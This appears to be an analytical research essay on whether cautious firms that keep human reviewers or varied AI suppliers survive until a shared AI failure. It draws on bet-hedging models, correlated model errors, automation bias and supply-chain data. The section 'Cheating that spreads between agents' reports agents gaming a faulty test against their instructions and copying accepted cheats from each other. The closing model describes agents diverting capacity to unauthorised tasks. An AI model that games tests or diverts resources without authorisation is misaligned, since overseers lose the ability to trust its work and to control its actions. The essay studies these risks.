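| 8% | 45% | 29% | 160 | 20% |
| 5% | 39% | 9% | 63 | 53% |
| 0% | 28% | 0.8% | 31 | 73% |

In general, if cautious firms disappear once their share falls to m, the chance that they do so before any failure is about

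(m/(1 − m))^(p/c),

where p is the yearly chance of failure and c is the gap in log growth between the two types in calm years. With a minimum of 5 per cent, this chance is about 5 per cent when c equals p, 23 per cent when c is twice p, and 55 per cent when c is five times p. Caution depends on failures being shared only when c is larger than p. So the more caution needs a shared failure to pay off, the more likely cautious firms are to disappear before it comes.

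Biologists have noticed the same difficulty. Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, points out that if bad years are rare, types that take more risk could outcompete safer ones for hundreds or even thousands of generations. King and Masel (2007), in *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios*, add that selection may be too weak to produce the best hedge against conditions that a finite population rarely meets.

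### Winning the contest, then dying out

*Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging* (Libby and Ratcliff, 2019) describes a model in which a well-protected type can lose to one that is bound to die out later. The population is 1,000 microbes, each in form A or form B. The forms differ only in which disasters kill them. Each round has a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, which kills every microbe of one form. Each survivor then has a 10 per cent chance of dying from other causes, and the remaining microbes reproduce until there are 1,000 again.

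Types differ in how often a parent of one form has offspring of the other. The fastest switchers' offspring always take the other form, while slow switchers' offspring do so 1 per cent of the time. Switching hedges against the two kinds of disaster through diversification.

The researchers also varied the chance that a disaster kills the same form as the previous one did. At 50 per cent, the last disaster does not help predict which form the next will kill. At 99 per cent, the same form suffers 100 disasters in a row on average, over about 1,000 rounds, before disasters switch to the other form.

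A type can die out in two ways. If all its members have the same form, a single disaster can kill them all, whether or not the type has competitors. Competitors can also replace a type gradually. When disasters keep killing form A, the fast switchers keep producing A offspring that soon die, and slow switchers fill some of the empty places. The fast switchers become slightly rarer with each disaster, until ordinary deaths remove the last of them.

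In simulations without competitors, slow switchers always died out within 100,000 rounds, while types whose offspring changed form at least 10 per cent of the time rarely did. In competition, the result depended on whether disasters kept hitting the same target. When the target was random, the fastest switchers did best, and slow switchers won less than 1 per cent of contests against them. When 99 per cent of disasters hit the same target as the one before, the fastest switchers won less than 1 per cent. Slow switchers would still have died out eventually, but this would have taken at least ten times as long as they took to eliminate their rivals.

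Libby and Ratcliff then let the switching rate evolve in 1,000 populations. When disasters nearly always repeated, the populations evolved towards a switching rate of 1 per cent, and all of them died out within 100,000 rounds. When disasters didn't tend to repeat, they evolved towards constant switching, and only six died out. Biologists use the term evolutionary suicide for adaptation that leads a population to extinction.

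The result depends on whether fast switchers disappear before a disaster eliminates the slow switchers. When the researchers made ordinary deaths 100 times rarer, fast switchers disappeared so slowly that the disaster usually came first. More frequent disasters have a similar effect. In Libby and Ratcliff's supplementary simulations, when the chance of disaster was 65 per cent per round, slow switchers died out sooner, on average, than they could win.

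### What carries over to firms

Firms, like these microbes, often compete for a limited number of places. In a fast-growing market, a cautious firm can lose share every year and still become larger. If it grows by 8 per cent a year, it will be 47 times its original size after 50 years, which may be more than enough to cover its fixed costs. If the number of customers is fixed, a falling share means fewer customers, and rivals can push the firm out. The outcome then depends, as in the model, on whether they do so before the failure comes.

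However, fast-switching microbes fall behind only when the same disaster keeps recurring, because both forms of microbe reproduce equally well in calm rounds. A cautious firm pays for its fallback every year, which should put it in a worse position than the fast switchers. A closer business parallel would be a long run of staff shortages, which repeatedly hurts firms that rely on human reviewers, followed by a fault in the AI system that all the surviving firms use.

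Extinction is also less final for an industry. In the basic model, nothing replaces the last microbe when it dies, but customers who still want a service will attract new firms. The microbes also switch at random, whereas managers can respond to near misses at other firms. Libby and Ratcliff suggest that organisms able to use warning signs might avoid evolutionary suicide. The model shows that competition can remove a protection that the survivors later need, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens in business.

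### When there are few competitors

The type with the higher geometric mean is less certain to win in a small population. *Beyond the (geometric) mean* (Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich, 2024) finds that selection can work against bet-hedging in small populations and for it in larger ones. This holds for both conservative and diversifying hedgers, and when the model is applied to published data on an annual poppy and on *Salmonella* bacteria. According to Okabe and colleagues, the switch comes at a population of about 100 when the types' geometric means differ by about 0.01. This is probably because one type often takes over a small population before a bad year comes, which favors the type that does better in ordinary years.

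*Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* seems to report the opposite, that small populations evolve safer strategies and large ones evolve the strategy with the highest average growth. In the main example, growth is fastest when about 80 per cent of offspring have a form that multiplies quickly in good times and dies quickly in bad ones, and the risk of extinction is lowest when almost none have it. Populations of up to 100 evolved a proportion between these two.

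The findings differ because the studies measure different things. Weissman and colleagues ask whether hedging has an advantage over a rival type within a population. In the other study, whole populations die out and start again, so safer strategies are present more of the time simply because populations that use them last longer. Similarly, a cautious new firm may struggle to spread in a small market, even though a small market of cautious firms is less likely to collapse.

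*Navigating Uncertainty* (Calvo, Muñoz and Galla, 2024) models a newcomer in a population whose existing members get the same payoff in all conditions. If conditions change slowly, a newcomer whose results vary a lot can have a better chance of taking over, even with a lower average payoff, because it may eliminate the steady type before conditions become unfavorable. Delegating firms could eliminate cautious ones in the same way during a long period without AI failures.

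Population size doesn't always matter this much. *The evolutionary advantage of heritable phenotypic heterogeneity* reports that the best switching rates in finite and infinite populations agree closely, even when the finite population's size varies tenfold.

More variable populations can also survive longer even when their geometric mean is lower. Okabe and colleagues compare specialists, much like those in the earlier rainfall example, with a mixed type that produces both kinds of offspring in equal numbers and has a higher geometric mean. All the populations start with 100 members and shrink on average. The mixed type is more likely to survive for about the first 30 generations, but the wet-year specialist is more likely to survive past about 40. The difference is so small by then that the researchers needed a million simulations to detect it.

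The reversal happens because the specialist's growth varies more. A steady decline of about 20 per cent a generation reduces 100 individuals to one in about 20 generations, but a specialist can have a lucky run of good years. A cautious firm that steadily loses customers in a market of fixed size has the same problem, because its low variation makes its decline more predictable and a lucky recovery less likely.

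### Separate markets

Cautious firms may last longer if full delegation is forbidden, or brings little gain, in some markets. Suppose these markets keep 5 per cent of an industry's capital in cautious firms, however long it takes for a failure to come. A failure that destroys 90 per cent of delegating firms' capital would then raise the cautious firms' share to about 34 per cent. Such markets can matter even if they are small, because a shared failure helps cautious firms most when they are rare.

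Refuges can also protect less cautious types. When Libby and Ratcliff linked two or more populations that had disasters independently, slow switchers survived for the full 100,000 rounds, because migrants restarted any population that died out. More migration favoured weaker protection. In simulations with ten linked populations and disasters that nearly always repeated, most of the winning types switched less than 1 per cent of the time when each microbe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving in a round, but none did when that chance was 1 in 100,000.

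Delegating firms could also move from a market that escaped a failure into one that didn't, and take customers that would otherwise have gone to cautious firms. They could not do this if a fault in a widely used AI model reached every market at once. Even then, a market full of cautious firms would be spared, as long as those firms did not depend on the same model.

Local competition can also favour caution when failures are independent. In Overton and Sharkey's model, when an individual dies, only its immediate neighbours compete to fill its place. If there are few neighbours, their good and bad luck does not average out, so selection can favour less variable types however large the population is. An economy with thousands of firms could therefore reward steady results if each customer chooses among only three or four local suppliers.

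### Patient owners

Waiting is hard for a firm whose owners judge its managers over a few years. With a 1 per cent yearly risk, a manager who stays for ten years has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure. If none comes, a delegating rival that started at the same size will be about 20 per cent larger by the end. The owners then can't tell from the firm's results whether the manager was careful or merely slow.

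Owners can make up the difference by taking smaller dividends or investing more. In the example, a cautious firm would keep pace with its rivals if its owners added capital worth about 1.9 per cent of the firm each year. They may have to do this for decades, and their successors have to agree. A family or foundation that intends to keep a firm for generations may be better placed to do so than a fund that has to sell its stake within ten years.

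### Cheap or hard-to-remove fallbacks

Cautious firms can wait longer for the failure if their fallback only slightly slows their growth. If they grow by 9.5 per cent instead of 8, they still hold 44 per cent of the market after 50 calm years. Firms can sometimes reduce risk a lot while giving up little growth. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* notes that some strategies vary noticeably less than the fastest-growing one but grow almost as fast on average. This is because growth changes very little near its maximum, so a small step towards safety barely reduces it, while each further step reduces it more.

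Bacteria hedge in this way with persisters, which make up less than 1 per cent of a population, according to *Stochasticity in the Genotype-Phenotype Map* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2016). A firm could do the same by keeping one small team working without AI instead of having people check everything. But a few surviving bacteria can multiply to replace the whole population, and a small team may not be able to expand before customers leave.

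Even a small disadvantage can matter over a long wait. Tanaka and Wahl (2022), in *Surviving environmental change*, study a trait that lowers reproductive success by 0.1 per cent in normal times but lets its carriers survive a sudden change in the environment. By the paper's formula, the average share of individuals carrying the trait before the change is about 45 per cent in populations of 100, 13 per cent in populations of 1,000 and 1 per cent in populations of 10,000. In small populations, chance affects the trait's frequency more than the disadvantage does, so the trait is often common. Larger populations lose it more reliably, but very large ones produce so many new mutants that some carriers are nearly always present. In many of the paper's examples, populations of intermediate size are therefore the most likely to die out.

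Selection has little effect on the trait if it reduces fitness by much less than one divided by the population size. A reduction of 0.01 per cent makes little difference in populations of up to 10,000. By analogy, a fallback may survive if its cost is too small to notice among the ordinary ups and downs of a firm's profits.

Hedging may also survive because it is hard to remove. Nichol and colleagues ask why bacteria keep persisters when natural selection should eliminate them between rare catastrophes. In their simulations, networks of interacting molecules determine which form each cell takes, and some network structures slow the loss of hedging even when conditions never change. Similarly, a long contract with a second supplier, or a rule that a licensed person must sign off on each decision, could stop a manager from dropping a firm's fallback after nine calm years.

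### New firms after the failure

Caution can also return after every cautious firm has gone. In Tanaka and Wahl's model, new mutants can rescue a population that had no carriers of a helpful trait when conditions changed, but only if they appear before it dies out. Suppose a population of 10,000 shrinks by 1 per cent a generation and carriers of the trait increase by 4 per cent. With the paper's default mutation rate, the chance of rescue is about 53 per cent. If the population shrinks by 10 per cent a generation, the chance is about 7 per cent, because a suitable mutant has less time to appear.

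Founders of new firms have an advantage over mutants because they can see what went wrong and try to avoid it. But a new firm needs time to find staff, equipment and customers, and it may struggle to hire people who can do the work without AI. If the failure lasts a week, the delegating firms will be running again before a new competitor can open, but new firms have a much better chance if it lasts two years.

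Easy entry also reduces a cautious firm's reward for lasting until the failure, because it shortens the time in which the firm can charge more. If new firms can start work within a few months, customers get their service back sooner, but a firm that has paid for a fallback for 50 years has only those months to recover the cost.

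## Do human oversight and different suppliers keep a firm out of the shared failure?

A cautious firm that survives until the shared failure gains nothing from it if it loses as much as everyone else. In the earlier example, with a 5 per cent yearly chance of a failure that costs delegating firms half their capital, cautious firms win in the long run only if they lose less than about 28 per cent of their own capital. Their fallback therefore has to prevent about 44 per cent of the damage. If damage is proportional to the number of tasks that go wrong, the fallback has to work in at least 44 per cent of the cases in which the main AI system fails.

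Whether it does depends on how reliable the fallback is and on how closely its failures match those of the main system. Suppose each fails on a share p of tasks, and their failures have correlation ρ. When the main system fails, the probability that the fallback fails too is

p + ρ(1 − p).

If failures are rare, the chance that the fallback fails when the main system has failed is close to ρ, the correlation between their failures. Two independent systems that each fail on 1 per cent of tasks would almost never fail together. With a correlation of 0.4, the fallback would fail about 41 per cent of the times the firm needed it. A fallback with a lower ρ also lowers the between-type correlation, because a cautious firm then shares fewer bad years with delegating firms.

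### Different programmers, same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. The method assumes that different programmers make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it and ran it on a million more.

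Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain the shared faults.

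In the same data, a second program gave substantial protection even though failures were not independent. By the paper's counts, when one program failed, another picked at random failed on the same test in only about 1.8 per cent of cases. This is 26 times the average failure rate, but a user who switched to the second program would still have avoided about 98 per cent of the failures. Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other applications and does not mean N-version programming never works. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who argued that several versions can make a system more reliable even if their failures are not independent.

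AI-written programs seem to have less of this protection. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models' solutions to 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs that voted on the answer achieved 43 to 44 per cent of the reliability gain they would have had if their failures were independent. When the same model wrote every program in the group, the figure was below 30 per cent.

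### Models from different makers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Having the same maker raised agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining mistakes matched, even if they came from different companies. As rival suppliers improve, a firm may therefore need its second supplier less often, but the second supplier may also be less help when the first is wrong.

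Some of these shared mistakes are errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. In some cases the models agreed because the question or its official answer was faulty.

Kim and colleagues measured whether two models give the same wrong answer, but a firm also suffers if its main model and its fallback are wrong in different ways. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They used 15 models from five families and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading verdicts, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8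 to 8.9 per cent. With a second method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

Joint failures can stay common even when a firm chooses a less correlated fallback, because they also depend on each model's error rate. Suppose a firm's main model fails on 10 per cent of tasks. If an equally accurate fallback's failures have a correlation of 0.36 with the main model's, the fallback fails in 42 per cent of the cases where the main model fails. With a correlation of 0.26, it fails in 33 per cent. But if the less correlated fallback fails on 20 per cent of all tasks, it fails in 51 per cent of those cases, so the firm would have done better with the more similar model.

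In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had two AI agents work on 6,000 tasks in each of three set-ups. They kept the first agent's model the same and varied the second's. An agent failed if it broke a strict rule of the task. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Second agent | Both agents failed | Second agent succeeded when the first failed | The same, if failures were independent |
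|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36.3% | 8% | 63% |
| Different model, same vendor | 38.2% | 3% | 49% |
| Different model, different vendor | 33.1% | 13% | 63% |

Failures were more strongly correlated when the agents shared a model. On Kendall's tau, a measure of association that is zero for independent failures, the pair with the same model scored 0.433 and the pair from different vendors scored 0.383. The second model from the same vendor did worst in the table, largely because it was weaker and failed on half of all tasks. On a measure that accounts for such differences in failure rates, changing the vendor made no consistent difference among pairs with different models.

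In all three set-ups, the second agent rescued far fewer than 44 per cent of the first agent's failures. However, all three models were small, and the second agent received the first one's work, so it could inherit a failure. Inherited failures can't be the whole explanation, because agents that worked separately on the same tasks also tended to fail together.

Comparing models two at a time can also hide the risk that they all fail together. Three models could each fail on half of all questions, with failures that are uncorrelated in every pair, and all three might never fail on the same question or might do so on a quarter of questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 per cent), while an estimate from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent.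 The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but it suggests that a firm could check its main model against each possible substitute and still underestimate the risk of an industry-wide failure.

All these studies measure everyday mistakes, many of them on hard questions. But a fault that one maker introduces in an update may not affect other makers' models. In that case, a second supplier could protect a firm almost completely, even if the two models usually make similar mistakes. None of these studies measures how often that happens.

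### Errors and outages

A model can also become unavailable without making any mistakes. Most firms reach AI models through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, and the provider can fail. A fallback that protects against a model's mistakes may be useless during an outage, and vice versa.

| Fallback | If the main model has a fault | If the main cloud provider goes down |
|---|---|---|
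| Same model, different cloud provider | Fails too | Works |
| Different model, same cloud provider | Works unless it has the same fault | Fails too |
| Different model, different cloud provider | Works unless it has the same fault | Works |
| Staff who can work without AI | Works if they notice the fault | Works for as many tasks as they can handle |

A firm may not know that its two AI suppliers rent from the same cloud provider. Suppose each supplier is down for ten hours a year because of its own independent faults, and both are down for another two hours when the cloud provider fails. A firm with one supplier loses twelve hours a year, while a firm with both loses just over two, because the suppliers' own faults coincide for less than a minute a year. The second contract prevents 83 per cent of the firm's downtime, but none of the downtime it shares with the cloud provider's other customers.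 Those two hours could matter more than the other ten if the firm hopes to gain ground on rivals during a shared failure.

Suppliers can also share sources of information. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared product recommendations from OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models often recommended different brands but tended to leave out the same lesser-known ones. The paper attributes the shared omissions to common sources on the web and in training data.

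A firm can easily notice an outage, so it knows when to switch, but it may see no sign of a shared error. If it uses a second model to check the first and both make the same error, the models agree. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that this agreement looks to a human overseer like a system working as intended.

Switching suppliers can make firms' failures correlated again if many choose the same substitute. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues gave 16 models and a group of people open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When participants were rewarded for answering differently from their partner, two copies of the same model still matched 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for two people. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did. If many firms let the same AI choose a new supplier during an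 outage, they could all switch to the same one and overload it.

### The case for sharing a model

In their April 2026 paper, Hedden and Raghavan criticize the worry about monoculture, but they agree that several equally good algorithms can lead to better decisions than one, because their different mistakes partly cancel out. They point out that everyone could share an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the others. It could do at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better, although they are not sure that building one is practical. They add that bias may be easier to find and correct when every decision comes from a single ranking.

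This is a good argument about the quality of decisions such as hiring. An ensemble makes fewer mistakes, but if every firm uses the same one, they all share the mistakes that remain, so a cautious firm gains no advantage over its competitors.

Combining current language models also tends to improve only slightly on the best single model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families vote on how pairs of sentences relate. The vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Kohli calculates that the nine models carried as much information as about 2.2 independent voters. By the same reasoning as Frank's effective sample size, even an unlimited number of similar models with the same average correlation of 0.39 would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent voters. Chen finds that combining models rarely beats the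 best one on tasks with answers that can be checked. A vote among models, or a system that picks one model's answer, can't be right when every model is wrong.

Firms can also benefit from variety in their AI systems. Ballestero and colleagues give an example with two firms that use AI to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If both systems use only the CVs, 69 per cent of each firm's new staff are highly productive. If one system uses the CVs and the other uses the letters, the figure rises to 73 per cent at both firms, though neither source is more informative. The firms then disagree more about whom to hire, so an applicant who misleads one is less likely to mislead the other.

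Some markets do not reward variety. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) model personalised pricing and find that firms sometimes give up accuracy to make their errors match a competitor's.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents from different suppliers can still fail together if they copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated by writing code that produced the faulty test's answer, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

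Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12 per cent were cheating by then.

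Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, but accepted cheats also spread to the other OpenAI models in the study and to two open models from other makers. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it encountered one. Changing supplier can therefore protect a firm from this kind of failure only if the new supplier's model resists copying.

Vaid's agents shared a record of their team's work, which agents at rival firms would not normally do. But rival firms may still use the same public code, and Vaid names code repositories as one channel through which a violation could spread. A bad shortcut that passes everyone's automatic checks could therefore spread through that code to firms that use different models.

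The cheating did not always carry over to new tasks. In a new task within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. A firm might therefore limit the spread by starting each task with a fresh agent and keeping rejected work out of its records.

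### Do people notice the error?

Human reviewers seem a more independent hedge than a second model, because they did not learn their job from the same training data. But a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may adopt it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45.5 per cent. If a firm's reviewers did equally well, only the most experienced would meet, narrowly, the 44 per cent required in the example at the start of this section.

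Reviewers may also have good reasons not to look closely. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result. Checking takes effort, and each extra bit finds fewer errors than the last. Checking helps only when the AI has made an error, so a more reliable AI gives the worker less reason to check.

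In the paper's example, a worker who is moderately good at both the task and the checking (β = 0.5 and α = 1 in its notation) checks less as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, the worker puts in enough effort to catch about 58 per cent of its errors. This falls to 44 per cent when the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and 21 per cent when it is right 90 per cent of the time. Once the AI is right more than about 94 per cent of the time, the worker stops checking altogether.

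Fewer errors get through overall, because the AI makes fewer. But when the worker stops checking, the firm misses the same errors as a rival that never hired a reviewer. It then loses as much as that rival in a shared failure, while still paying the reviewer's salary. A firm could encourage workers to check by raising the penalty for missing an error, though Huang and colleagues find that changing incentives can have uneven effects on the value of a worker's output to the firm.

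### Can people take over?

When the AI stops working, staff have to do the task themselves, and they may have lost some of the skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

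The study was observational, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. If AI caused the fall, the doctors lost about a fifth of their ability to find adenomas, which would weaken a human fallback without making it useless. These doctors were experienced and still performed colonoscopies, with and without AI. Staff who only approve an AI's decisions get less practice and could lose more of their skill, and new staff may never acquire it.

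Skilled staff can still be too few or too slow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists too little reaction time and too little reach among the ways people can lose control of a system. Suppose an insurer's AI settles 10,000 claims a day, and the insurer keeps 20 people who can each settle 25 a day without it. If the AI fails, they can handle 5 per cent of the work. To handle 44 per cent, the insurer would need 176 people. A small team can do much better if a few tasks matter most. If the largest 5 per cent of claims made up half the insurer's business, the same 20 people could protect that half.

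More staff would not help with damage that happens before anyone notices the failure. A payment system that sends 1,000 wrong payments a minute will have sent 30,000 if its operators take half an hour to stop it. Staff are more useful in a long outage, when they know at once that the AI has stopped and have time to bring in help.

Having staff do part of the work without AI every day would make them better at both jobs. They would keep their skills, and because they would not see the AI's answers first, they could check it independently. Suppose the insurer's 20 people settle 500 randomly chosen claims a day without AI, and the insurer compares their decisions with those the AI would have made. If a faulty update made the AI settle one claim in a hundred wrongly, the first day's sample would include about five of those errors. The insurer would notice them only if the staff made few mistakes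 of their own.

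## How much of the damage reaches firms that did not fail?

An insurer whose staff can settle every claim without AI still needs garages to repair cars, banks to make payments and customers who can afford their premiums. If those businesses relied on the AI system that failed, the insurer loses income even though its own operations still work. This indirect damage is part of L′, the share of its capital that a cautious firm loses in a shared failure.

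Indirect damage doesn't always reduce the reward for caution. If the failure leads to a slump in which every firm loses the same fraction of what it has left, the slump doesn't change market shares.

The reward for caution shrinks when delegating firms have already lost the sales that indirect damage would have taken from them. Suppose delegating firms can't work for 30 days. A cautious firm can keep working, but it buys parts from delegating firms and has only ten days' stock. It loses 20 days of sales while its delegating rivals lose 30, so its fallback prevents a third of the damage, less than the 44 per cent it needed in the earlier example. Two weeks of stock would be enough, but storing parts also costs money.

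### Suppliers

*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) measures how far such damage spreads between firms, using 41 American natural disasters that each lasted less than 30 days and did more than $1 billion of damage. Listed American companies must name any customer that provides over 10 per cent of their sales, so the researchers could link suppliers to customers. They left out pairs based within 300 miles of each other, because one disaster might have hit both.

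When a disaster hit suppliers, their sales growth fell by 3.3 to 4.5 percentage points, and their customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 points. Sales did not rebound afterwards, and the customers' shares lost about 1 per cent of their value. These suppliers provided only about 2.5 per cent of their customers' inputs by cost, yet customers lost $2.40 in sales for each dollar of sales the suppliers lost.

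Nearly all of this damage came from inputs that were hard to replace. Customers' sales growth fell by 4 to 5 percentage points when the supplier made differentiated goods, but barely fell when it made standard goods. *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains*, a 2025 paper, cites a similar finding by Sanz that American firms' shipments of specialised inputs fell by 73 per cent in the month after a flood hit a supplier. Shipments of generic inputs barely changed because the firms switched suppliers.

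Firms find it harder to switch suppliers when the alternatives have failed too. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) models supply networks in which a supplier becomes harder to replace as a shock hits more of its industry. Suppose every supplier in an industry can raise output by 10 per cent. If 5 per cent of them fail, the others can replace all the lost output. If half fail, the others can replace only a tenth of the lost output.

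Barrot and Sauvagnat did not find larger effects when a disaster hit more than 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the supplier's industry. But in half of their cases the disaster hit less than about 8 per cent of the industry, so their data contain little evidence about failures that stop most of an industry.

### The 2011 earthquake

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, followed the damage from Japan's 2011 earthquake further along the supply chain. They used a credit agency's records of about 750,000 firms and their trading partners. To separate the effect of trading links from the direct effect of the earthquake, they excluded firms in the four worst-hit prefectures and compared the rest by how many links separated them from firms in the disaster area. Firms at least five links away served as the control group.

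| Firms | Fall in sales growth, US disasters | Fall in sales growth, 2011 earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Hit directly | 3.3 to 4.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Their customers | 2 to 3 points | 3.8 points |
| Their suppliers | not in these estimates | 3.1 points |
| Their customers' customers | not in these estimates | 2.8 points |
| Their suppliers' suppliers | not in these estimates | 2.1 points |

The effect also appeared in western Japan, which has a separate electricity grid and had no power shortage. It almost vanished when the researchers replaced the real network with a random one. The effect was smaller among firms with a single plant, at 2.3 points for both customers and suppliers. The 3.3-point figure for firms in the disaster area probably understates the direct damage, because the sample includes only firms with sales figures for all three years, which excludes those that closed.

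Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. In their model, the reduction would have been 0.21 points if the disaster area had no trading links with the rest of the country.

A firm that lost a few points of sales growth would still be ahead of rivals that had lost half their capital. But the four prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of Japan's output, and most of the firms' other partners were still operating. An AI failure could stop many of a firm's suppliers at once.

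A firm's fallback is worth more if its suppliers have one too. Suppose a cautious firm needs three parts, each from a different supplier that it can't replace. If half of all suppliers keep a fallback and the firm chose its three at random, the chance that all three keep working through a shared failure is one in eight. If only one supplier in twenty keeps a fallback, the chance is one in 8,000. Shared failures usually help cautious firms most when such firms are rare, but dependence on suppliers makes caution more valuable when it is common.

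A cautious firm could choose suppliers with fallbacks, if it can find out which ones have them. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a sector can come to depend on a few AI providers in a way that individual firms can't see. He also warns that a model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. A supplier with this problem would deliver faulty parts instead of none, and the buyer might use them before anyone noticed.

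### Customers and payments

The 3.1-point fall among suppliers to Japan's disaster area shows that a firm can also suffer when its customers stop buying. A customer may stop buying even if it did not fail itself. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that when a disaster hit one specialised supplier, the customer's other suppliers lost sales as well. For example, a car maker that can't get brakes may stop ordering seats, so the seat maker loses sales even if it has a perfect fallback.

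Firms can depend on their rivals in this way. In December 2008 Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, told a US Senate committee that the collapse of General Motors or Chrysler would threaten Ford, because 80 per cent of their supplier networks overlapped. Nearly a quarter of Ford's top dealers also owned franchises of the other two. A cautious firm that expects to gain customers when its rivals fail may first lose suppliers those rivals helped to keep in business.

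*Uncertainty of Supply Chains* (2024) cites evidence from East Asia that firms with more varied customers and suppliers withstand disruption better. This variety helps less if all the customers use the same AI.

Unpaid bills can do as much harm as lost orders. A firm that gives its customers 60 days to pay is owed about 16 per cent of a year's sales at any time. If customers never pay a fifth of that, the firm loses 3.3 per cent of a year's sales, or two thirds of its annual profit at a 5 per cent margin. Even a delay can put a firm out of business if it has to pay wages this week and its bank's AI has stopped processing transfers. Cash reserves would help a firm survive the delay, but human reviewers would not.

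### A risk that all firms create together

So far the chance of a shared failure has been a fixed number, p. In Pinter's model of market discipline, from November 2026, it depends on how much computing capacity AI agents across the economy divert to unauthorised tasks. Call this total X. The chance of a loss that hits everyone is then

p(X) = 1 − exp(−ξX),

where ξ measures how strongly diversion raises the risk. (Pinter writes q for this probability.) Diversion could raise it because an agent interferes with systems outside its own firm, or because trouble at one firm spreads through shared systems.

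The model contains a very large number of identical firms, each too small to affect wages or p. The owner knows what the agent values but can't enforce how it uses the firm's capacity, and hires workers after the agent has chosen. If the common loss then occurs, every worker and owner loses the same fraction L of their income. The agent maximises

(1 − pL) × profit + proxy score.

The proxy score is the agent's reward for the unauthorised task. p reduces only the first term, so a higher risk encourages diversion, while prices discourage it. If p is fixed, there is only one equilibrium (a level of diversion at which no agent wants to change its choice), but there can be several if p depends on X.

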